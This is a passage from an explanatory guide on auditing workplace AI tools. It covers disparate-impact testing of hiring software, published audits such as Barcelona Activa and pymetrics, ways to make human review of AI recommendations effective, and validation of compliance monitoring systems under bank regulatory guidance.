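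Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, so they also tried dividing them in the same proportions as the known applicants. About 43 of Calder's 100 missing people would then be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.67 and 1.09, which still includes 0.80.

Calder also knows how many of the 100 passed. If 27 did, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.54, if every unknown applicant who passed was a man and every one who failed was a woman, to 1.16 in the reverse case. The low figure is below 0.58 because the men's rate is no longer fixed. Further calculation can't narrow this range, so Calder needs more people to fill in the form. Explaining that recruiters never see it is probably the best way to persuade them.

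### Splitting the results and repeating the test

The January and February figures combine two kinds of job. Splitting them could give this result.

| Vacancy | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate scheme | 40 of 200 (20%) | 51 of 255 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Driver | 80 of 200 (40%) | 18 of 45 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 69 of 300 (23%) | 0.77 |

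Within each job, women pass at the same rate as men. The combined gap appears because most of the women applied to the graduate scheme, which is harder to get into. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Equal overall pass rates can also hide a disadvantage for women in one job and an advantage in another.

The analyst should also look at combinations such as women over 50, since a tool can select women and older people at acceptable rates overall and still reject too many older women. But each split leaves fewer people in each group, and more comparisons produce more false alarms. Even for a tool with no bias, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level. It is safer to choose the main comparisons in advance and treat any other differences as leads to check against the next period's data.

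Calder should repeat the test every month, combining several months of data for jobs with few applicants, and run it again after any change to the model or the cut-off. It should also decide beforehand what happens after a bad result. For instance, if the ratio within one job is below 0.80 and the difference is statistically significant, the head of recruitment could be required to turn off automatic rejection until someone finds the cause.

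### The Barcelona Activa audit

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered jobseekers with employers' vacancies. It uses TalentClue, a commercial platform for searching and ranking candidates. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

The audit traced seven stages of the hiring process. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and queries TalentClue, which returns a filtered list of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and decides. Nobody recorded which search terms the analysts chose, whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age, which candidates the search excluded, or why an analyst passed over a candidate.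 Neither the agency nor the auditors could see TalentClue's matching and ranking logic, or any fairness tests of it.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal when the audit split them by salary and hours.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
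| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage in the full-time and better-paid jobs. The agency also matched them to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than for men, and there was such a gap in 15 of 20 sectors. The difference in shortlisting rates also varied with age. Analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men aged 46 to 55, a ratio the audit gives as 0.77. Among candidates aged 16 to 25, the ratio was 0.94. Candidates with degrees and other higher qualifications had shortlisting rates about 40% below those of high school graduates, perhaps because employers thought them overqualified. This affected women more because they held most of the degrees.

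Anyone who had tested the shortlists instead of the hires would have found the problem without splitting the data, because the gap in shortlisting across all jobs was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017. The figure for hires is also less reliable, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what employers do with a shortlist.

By 2022 the gap had narrowed to under 1.3 percentage points. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, and percentage-point gaps tend to shrink when rates fall. The ratio between the men's and women's rates also seems to have improved, from very roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9, assuming the two rates were equally far from the overall rate. The audit found no record of retraining or a deliberate correction, and it does not show whether the process became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed. Testing the service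 only in 2017 would have led to a different verdict from testing it only in 2022.

Some other findings rest on very few cases. The audit reports an impact ratio of 0.295 for non-binary candidates, based on 285 entries. About 10 of these led to a shortlist place, compared with about 34 at the men's rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the disadvantage is uncertain. Candidates from outside the EU, with only 242 entries, had a ratio of 0.63 compared with Spanish candidates. The audit could not account for their language skills or whether Spain recognised their qualifications. Galdón-Clavell labels both results indicative.

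The larger findings also need caution. About 24% of records were missing the candidate's gender. No records showed skills or experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. The significance tests treat each entry as separate even though one candidate can appear in many, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The audit therefore shows that outcomes differed, but not whether the platform, the analysts, the employers or the pool of candidates caused the differences.

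Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas.ai, the firm whose method the audit used. The work was part of an EU-funded research project. Eticas also sells software for measuring and monitoring bias (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*), so it stands to gain from the audit's recommendation that organisations monitor continuously. The change between 2017 and 2022 still supports that recommendation, and a deployer can do much of the monitoring itself. For Barcelona Activa, the obvious first step would be to record the analysts' search terms and filters.

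### The pymetrics audit

In an earlier audit, in the summer of 2020, researchers from Northeastern University had access to the code, which the Barcelona auditors lacked. They examined pymetrics, a startup that screened job applicants with computer games derived from psychological studies. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the results in 2021 in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which calls the approach a "cooperative audit" because the company opened its source code and data to outsiders.

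For each job, pymetrics asked between 50 and 100 of the employer's best current staff to play the games. It trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of other players, then used the model to find applicants who played similarly. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their sex and ethnicity. Impact ratios depend on where the employer sets the pass mark, so pymetrics checked them at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. The company said that if it could not find a model with impact ratios of at least 0.80 at both, it released none.

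The auditors asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether demographic data leaked into the training, and whether an attacker could corrupt it. They also asked whether safeguards would catch human error or manipulation, and whether any hidden assumption could defeat the test. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. Kun presents the case as accountability done well, and says the company would have had 30 days to fix any problems before publication.

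Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although Wilson and colleagues state that the company's staff neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results. More importantly, the audit covered only pre-release tests. The company said it kept testing its models on real applicants, but the auditors did not check those results. The test players came from pymetrics' own database, in equal numbers from each group, and one employer's applicants might score differently.

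The pymetrics auditors could therefore say that the company's procedure worked as described, but they could not say what happened to applicants. The auditors in Barcelona knew much about what happened to candidates but almost nothing about how the software had ranked them.

### Whether the tool picks good employees

If Calder chose its drivers with a program that scored CVs at random, the program would still pass all the tests above, given enough applicants. Men and women would get through at about the same rate, so the impact ratio would be close to 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, calls this kind of result an "illusion of neutrality" and notes that fairness audits often assume the tool is competent.

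Validity is how far a score measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, treats it as the central question about any screening device under civil rights law. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) want auditors to examine the assumptions used to justify a hiring tool. For pymetrics, the main assumption would be that applicants who play games the way an employer's best current staff do will also work the way they do. All five questions in the pymetrics audit concerned fairness, so the audit could not show whether this assumption was true.

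To check its ranker, Calder could compare the scores of drivers it hired last year with their later accident records and whether they stayed. If drivers who scored 80 do no better than those who scored 45, the ranker is probably not worth having. But Calder has no work records for people it rejected, so it cannot tell whether the cut-off of 40 is in the right place unless it interviews a random sample of applicants who scored below it and hires some of them. The measure of good work may also be biased. If depot managers unfairly give women lower reviews, a ranker that accurately predicts those reviews will reproduce the unfairness. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes research by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring, in which models that looked unbiased had a 10% disparity once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

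A tool can also be valid and still have a low impact ratio. Suppose a lifting test for warehouse staff predicts who can do the work, but women pass it less often than men. US law allows the test if it is job-related and necessary, although the employer can still lose a discrimination case if it refuses an equally good alternative that excludes fewer women. Calder might find, for example, that a cheap lifting aid makes the test unnecessary. If a tool has a low ratio and no evidence of validity, the employer has little reason to keep it.

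### Disabled applicants and people who never applied

Selection rates are a poor way to detect unequal outcomes for disabled applicants. Many do not disclose a disability, and the CVs of those who do disclose one have little in common. A deaf applicant may have an uninterrupted career, while one who spent two years in hospital has a gap that lowers their score. A combined rate for disabled applicants would average the two and could look normal. The pymetrics games had built-in adjustments for colour-blindness and dyslexia, which shows how specific the barriers can be. Calder would learn more by having disabled people try out its application form, checking how the ranker scores CVs with career gaps, and letting applicants ask for a person to read their CV instead.

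The impact ratio also covers only the people who applied. If an advertisement puts off all but the most determined women, those who remain may pass at least as often as men, and the ratio will look excellent. To find this problem, an employer has to compare its applicants with the people who could have applied. The Barcelona audit did this using official labour statistics and found no candidates aged 55 and over in the agency's data, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people may never have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records from the dataset. The impact ratio could not have revealed their absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

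## Making human review of AI recommendations effective

An impact ratio describes hundreds of applicants at once, so it cannot show whether the ranker misread a particular CV. Organisations rely on human review to find such errors, with a person checking an individual output before or after it takes effect. At Calder, recruiters read the CVs ranked highest, and a compliance officer reads each misconduct alert.

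### What a reviewer needs

A recruiter at Calder who had eight hours to read the 500 highest-ranked CVs would have less than a minute for each. At five minutes each, the job would take about 42 hours. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that the time needed depends on the judgement involved. A recruiter can see at a glance that an applicant has no driving licence, but needs longer to judge whether six years in a warehouse prepare someone to run one.

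Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. If Calder's screen shows only the fields the parser extracted, no recruiter will notice that the parser left out a part-time job. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Even with that information, reviewers can run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Similarly, a compliance officer who doubts a fuel alert should compare the claim with the lorry's mileage,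 which will reveal more than rereading the alert.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to overrule the system without being penalised for it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients reported with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. But according to the European Union report, managers set targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. A compliance officer at Calder who must close 60 alerts a day has a similar incentive to skip proper review.

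Even a little extra work can discourage people from disagreeing with an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when the correction took more effort. If Calder's form asks for a written reason only when a recruiter disagrees with the ranker, agreeing will always be quicker. The form should ask for a short reason in both cases or in neither.

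### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. A compliance officer makes an error of omission by not checking a false expense claim because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission by opening a case because of an alert even though the receipts are in order. According to research reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), training can reduce the bias but does not eliminate it.

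The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. This can also lead to worse decisions. Green cites research showing that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually misjudge when to depart from it. Human judgement is also not a neutral standard for checking a machine. In the field experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments.

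A good reviewer therefore has to reject the software's bad advice and accept its good advice. An employer that counts only how often reviewers disagree with the software cannot tell whether they are doing either.

### Experiments with biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to racially biased AI recommendations. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States. The participants came from an online panel and were not selected for recruiting experience.

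For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so a careful participant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The first round had no AI advice. Later rounds included simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

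| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

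Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect them from its bias. When it strongly favoured non-white candidates for these jobs, even people who rated its advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than people with no advice. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

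The experiment shows why reviewing recommendations individually is a weak defence against bias. A recruiter who sees two white men recommended for one vacancy has little reason to object, since both are suitable. The bias becomes visible only when someone adds up the recommendations for many vacancies. The experiment does not show how often people would accept an obvious mistake, because the four main candidates were equally qualified and nobody had to pick a worse applicant to follow the AI.

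Professionals behaved differently in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

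In the study, 460 participants decided without AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, they followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

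The advice still affected which candidates were successful. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when participants used the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Frequent disagreement with a biased tool therefore does not prove that reviewers have removed its bias.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to explain why one group followed the AI so much more closely. The professionals had money at stake and had stated their own preferences beforehand, while the online participants were choosing among equal options under time pressure. Any of these differences could matter, but neither study isolated their effects.

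### Whether experience helps

People might learn to use AI advice better after months of working with it, and evidence from courts gives this idea some support. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that automated recommendations had less influence on judges over time, and gives this as a reason to worry less about automation bias. The first randomised field trial of such recommendations, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes. But judges who ignore a tool may ignore its good advice along with the bad. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

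Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with recruiters, found that those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. Experienced recruiters accounted for this effect. An AI that is usually right may give people less practice at noticing when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related argument that supervising automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs. An employer could have recruiters assess some CVs without AI to keep in practice, rather than deliberately buy a worse system.

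*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations led participants to say yes on weaker evidence than they otherwise would have. Experts were better at telling good cases from bad, but the recommendations lowered their standard of evidence too. An experienced recruiter at Calder who normally wants two years of driving experience might accept one year if the ranker scores the applicant 85.

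### Oversight as an excuse

Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assumed people could correct the software's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggested they could not. Officials can then adopt a tool they do not fully trust, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. Green recommends that organisations improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent correction.

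One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not to let it determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green objects that a tool is useless if it never changes a decision, and has to be good enough to justify changing one if it does. A judge's involvement does not show that the tool is accurate or fair.

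Oversight can also move blame away from the people who chose the tool. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest person, who may have had little control over it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored problems with the filters that started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that blaming them alone hides the decisions of the designers, managers and regulators.

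Something similar happened in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If Calder's compliance officer misses a fraud among 60 alerts that day, investigators should ask who set the target of 60 as well as who closed the alert.

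### When review can work

The usual reply to Green is that human review fails because organisations do it badly, and that it would work if reviewers had enough time, information and authority. Green accepts that better design could improve review, but says how much is an open question. As an example of review working, he cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the errors made by software that scores reports of child neglect and abuse.

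In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could overrule the AI freely, could see how it weighed each characteristic and had a financial reason to choose well, but the generic AI still made their choices more discriminatory. They lacked feedback and clear guidance, and said in follow-up interviews that they needed to know when to override the AI and whether their decisions had been right. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so telling reviewers to be fair may achieve little if the company rewards something else.

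Human reviewers are more likely to catch errors that they can recognise in a single case from independent evidence, such as a CV that lists a driving licence the parser missed. They are much less likely to catch a small preference spread across thousands of plausible recommendations. Calder should use people for the first kind of error and the statistical tests described earlier for the second. Walter (2023) goes further in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, arguing that organisations should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This is a high bar, but an employer can test fairly cheaply whether its reviewers meet it.

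### Agreement rates and seeded errors

Many organisations already know how often their reviewers agree with the software. Police in Spain, for example, use a system called VioGén to judge how much danger a person faces from domestic violence. According to the European Union report, an external audit found that officers accepted its recommendations 95% of the time. Such a high rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything, or that the system is usually right.

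The rate at which Calder's recruiters agree with AI recommendations is informative only if Calder also knows how many of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the recruiters agree with 98% of 1,000 recommendations, and 20 of the 1,000 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would overrule exactly those 20, but a careless one who overruled 20 at random would have the same agreement rate and would usually catch none of the errors. If 200 recommendations were wrong, 98% agreement would mean that at least 180 errors had got through.

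Calder can measure how often its recruiters catch the AI's errors by planting some. X-ray security screening uses a technique called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells the operator at once whether they spotted them. Calder could do the same with invented CVs, mixed in with real ones and removed before they affect anyone's application. If it plants 50 known errors and recruiters catch 20, the catch rate is 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 54%, so a rise to 46% the following month would not prove an improvement.

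Breaking the result down by type of error shows what to fix.

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker treats an applicant without a driving licence as qualified | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| Parser leaves out a part-time job | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Recruiters catch most of the licence errors because the licence field is on their screen, but they miss nearly all the other errors because the original CV is two clicks away. Calder should put the CV beside the score and repeat the test, rather than discipline recruiters for a problem caused by the screen's design.

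Calder should also plant 50 recommendations it knows to be correct. Otherwise a recruiter who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If recruiters overrule five of the 50, they wrongly reject 10% of good advice. Seeded errors need to resemble real ones, since a high catch rate on absurd mistakes would be falsely reassuring, and past errors are a good source. Reviewers should know that the tests take place but not which cases are planted. They should see their results afterwards, which would provide some of the feedback that the HR and banking staff asked for.

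### Judging first, then seeing the AI's answer

Another way to limit automation bias is to have people decide before they see what the AI recommends. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that this reduces over-reliance, although people prefer and trust designs that show the answer immediately. The preference is understandable, because forming a judgement first takes more work and uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

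Calder could therefore do this for a sample, perhaps 50 of the 500 highest-ranked CVs, chosen at random and shuffled so that their order does not reveal the ranking. The recruiter records a decision with the score hidden, then sees the score and can change the decision. If recruiters change 15 decisions and a later check finds that nine changes were improvements and six were mistakes, the ranker has helped slightly. If they always move towards the score and are usually wrong to do so, Calder has evidence of automation bias among its staff.

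### Random second reviews

A second person can check some of the first reviewer's decisions. Seeing the first decision may influence the second reviewer in the same way that an AI's recommendation does, so it is better for both to judge separately and compare their answers afterwards.

The sample has to include cases the system did not flag. For the CV ranker, that means applicants below the cut-off, and for the misconduct-alert system, expense claims with no alert. Checking only alerts would reveal false alarms but none of the fraud the software missed. Calder could review 1% of all cases at random and a larger share of those close to the cut-off, where small errors change the result. It should report the two groups separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

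Disagreement between two reviewers does not show which of them is right. A third person can settle a few cases, but if two experienced recruiters disagree about 30 of 100 CVs, the main problem is probably vague criteria. Second reviews also usually come after the decision has taken effect, so Calder needs a way to reopen an application when a review finds a mistake. Otherwise, the applicant will gain nothing from the review.

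### Learning from appeals

People affected by a decision often know things that reviewers cannot see. A rejected driver knows about the part-time job the parser missed, and a driver accused of a false fuel claim may know that the depot's pump was broken. An appeal therefore gives the organisation a chance to correct the decision and learn how its system fails.

Appeals are a poor measure of how often it fails. Green points out that they put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. Suppose 40 of 9,500 rejected applicants appeal and Calder upholds 10 of the appeals. As an estimate of the error rate among all rejections, 25% is too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and 10 in 9,500 is too low because most applicants do not know why they were rejected. Only the random second reviews can provide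 an estimate. If nobody appeals, Calder should first check whether the rejection email mentions that they can.

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide each appeal and record whether the data, the model, the cut-off or a person caused the error. When an appeal reveals that the parser missed a part-time job, Calder should check every other application for the same fault and reconsider everyone affected, whether or not they appealed. The corrected cases can then go into the next round of seeded tests.

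## Checking the software that does compliance work

The compliance officer who reads Calder's misconduct alerts can judge only the claims and messages that the software flags. Someone else has to find out what it passes over. Banks have the most experience with this because many countries require them to look for money laundering and send inspectors to check how they do it.

### How the software raises an alert

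Banks use transaction monitoring to find payments that suggest money laundering, fraud or other crimes. The simplest systems apply rules, which banks call scenarios. One rule might flag any customer who deposits more than £9,000 in cash across three or more branches in a week. Other systems use a statistical model to score how far each payment departs from the customer's usual behaviour, and raise an alert above a chosen score. An analyst then closes the alert or passes it to a more senior colleague. If the bank has reasonable grounds for suspicion, it must send a report to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports for investigators.

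Sanctions screening compares the names and accounts on a payment with official lists of sanctioned people and organisations. It has to happen before the money moves, whereas transaction monitoring normally runs afterwards. The software scores how similar the names are, because an exact-match search would miss "Aleksandr Petrov" on the list if the payment form had "Alexander Petroff". A low threshold for stopping a payment holds up money going to many innocent people called Petrov, while a high one lets through some payments that the bank should have blocked.

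Message-scanning software searches staff emails and chats for phrases such as "delete this", or uses a language model to judge whether a conversation looks like bribery or collusion. Calder's version relies on a list of English phrases, so it is of little use for messages the Rotterdam staff write in Dutch. It also does not cover anything people send from their own phones. Scanning can change how staff behave towards each other, which is a problem for their managers as well as for compliance.

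### When compliance owns the tool

When a head of compliance runs the alert system and has 2,000 unread alerts, they have a reason to raise the threshold for alerts, and nobody in the department is well placed to object.

The arrangement is common in banks. In its plan for meeting New York's monitoring rules, Standard Chartered (2017) named its financial crime compliance unit as the owner of both transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. The unit would also sign the annual certificate for them, with the board's endorsement. The bank gave roles to its model governance, assurance and internal audit teams as well, so the unit would not be the only one checking its work. *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires the compliance officer, the money laundering reporting officer or senior management to approve changes to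 a monitoring system. Under this rule, a junior analyst cannot change a threshold alone, but the compliance officer can still do so without anyone else's approval.

At Calder, the data team could test the alert system, because it neither built nor uses that system. The team should report the results to the finance director or the board, since a head of compliance who received them first could withhold them.

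### Model validation, step by step

Model validation is independent testing of whether a model works as intended and where it fails. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the standard approach in April 2011 in a letter numbered SR 11-7. It covered all kinds of bank models, including those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main steps.

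The validator first checks conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits the purpose. Suppose Calder's system flags any fuel claim more than 30% above the depot's average. If most drivers at one depot inflate their claims, the average rises, none of them stands out, and the system misses the fraud even though its calculations are correct.

The validator next checks the data. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats data as part of a model's design, but data deserves separate attention in monitoring software because the software cannot flag a payment it never receives. The validator compares the number of payments in the company's ledger with the number the system received. If the ledger has 100,000 and the system received 97,000, someone has to find the other 3,000, which may all come from one depot whose accounts nobody connected to the system.

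Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with what happened. The validator can run past frauds through the system and count how many raise an alert. This tends to overstate how much fraud the software catches, because the company knows mostly about frauds that its existing controls caught. The validator can help correct for that by also testing invented cases and checking random samples of payments that raised no alert.

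Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as conditions change. If fuel prices rise by a quarter, a limit set in pounds will flag many honest drivers. Counting each rule's alerts every month would reveal this. A drop from 40 alerts a month to none needs investigation as much as a jump to 400.

At every stage, somebody has to be able to dispute the owner's choices. The guidance calls this "effective challenge" and requires the people who do it to have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. It also says that the quality of validation depends more on rigour than on the validators' position in the organisation. That is sensible for a small bank that cannot afford a separate department, but it is risky for compliance software, because its owner is usually the person other departments go to for an independent opinion. Internal auditors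 generally check whether the validators did their work properly, rather than repeating it.

The same steps apply to software bought from a vendor, even one that keeps its code secret. Validation should normally come before first use. If a bank cannot wait, the guidance suggests limiting the model's uses or watching its performance more closely.

### Estimating what the software missed

A false alarm might take an analyst 20 minutes, and the company has a record of it because somebody closed the alert. When the software misses a case, nothing is recorded, the launderer or dishonest employee carries on, and a bank may have failed in its legal duty to report. False alarms also do harm, since a large number of them can hide genuine cases and an unfounded accusation can damage an innocent employee. Because managers can count false alarms every week, they are under constant pressure to reduce them.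 The quickest way is to raise the alert threshold, which increases the number of missed cases.

Threshold testing estimates how many reportable payments the software misses. Suppose a bank's software scores payments from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70 or above. Last quarter, 5,000 payments scored between 60 and 69. Reviewers pick 400 of them at random, investigate each as if it had raised an alert, and find four that the bank should have reported.

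4 / 400 = 1%, and 1% × 5,000 = 50 missed cases

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four cases. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.27% to 2.54%, or roughly 14 to 127 missed cases. Sampling 1,600 payments and finding 16 missed cases would narrow the range to about 30 to 80. If the reviewers had found none in the 400, the 5,000 could still have included up to about 37 reportable payments.

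The bank can now estimate its catch rate. If alerts led to 150 correct reports in the same quarter, the software caught about 150 of 200 reportable payments, or 75%. The range for missed cases puts the rate between 54% and 91%. These figures are probably too high because they ignore payments that scored below 60.

Lowering the threshold to 60 would add 5,000 alerts a quarter. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 1,670 hours, or 33 hours for every reportable payment found. It might be better to check what the four missed payments have in common. If three came from newly opened accounts, a lower threshold for new accounts might catch most such cases with far fewer alerts. The bank should test that idea on a fresh sample, because three payments are too few to establish a pattern.

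### The US guidance in force

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and withdrew a 2021 statement on how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

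The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The regulators considered both too new and fast-changing to include. They announced in the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they would soon ask for information on how banks use these kinds of AI. The guidance also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

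On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, which the US government adopted this autumn and also applies to ordinary AI tools. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

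| Tool at a national bank | US guidance on testing it |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule with no statistical or financial theory behind it | None in the April 2026 guidance |
| Statistical model that scores payments | April 2026 guidance |
| Generative AI or agent that investigates alerts | OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners |

The bank's legal duty to detect and report suspicious payments is the same in all three cases. The OCC's framework rates risk by the possible consequences of a failure rather than by how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can send payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

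Suppose a bank lets an AI agent close alerts that it judges harmless. When the agent is wrong, the bank misses a case that its monitoring system had flagged. The framework distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who watches the system and can step in. With thousands of closures a day, the second person will see only a few, so the bank would need to re-investigate a random sample. It should also give the agent the same 100 alerts several times, because generative AI can reach different conclusions from identical facts. According to Morrison Foerster, examiners may consider whether monitoring covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. An agent could be right 99.9% of the time and still close the one alert about a terrorist group.

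### New York's annual certificate

In June 2016, New York State's Department of Financial Services finalised Part 504 of its regulations, a binding rule on transaction monitoring and sanctions screening at banks and some other financial firms it regulates. The department had found serious deficiencies in several firms' anti-money-laundering programmes, as the accounting firm Crowe recounts in *AML Compliance and NYDFS Part 504 Certification*.

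Part 504 applies to manual systems and fixed rules as well as statistical models. The text, which Justia reproduces, requires firms to test monitoring systems end to end, before and after they go live. Where relevant, the tests must cover how data enters the system, the logic of each scenario, model validation and the final output. Firms must identify every source of relevant data, write down their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep reviewing whether the thresholds still make sense. If they find something that needs material improvement, they must document the problem and the planned repair for the regulator to inspect.

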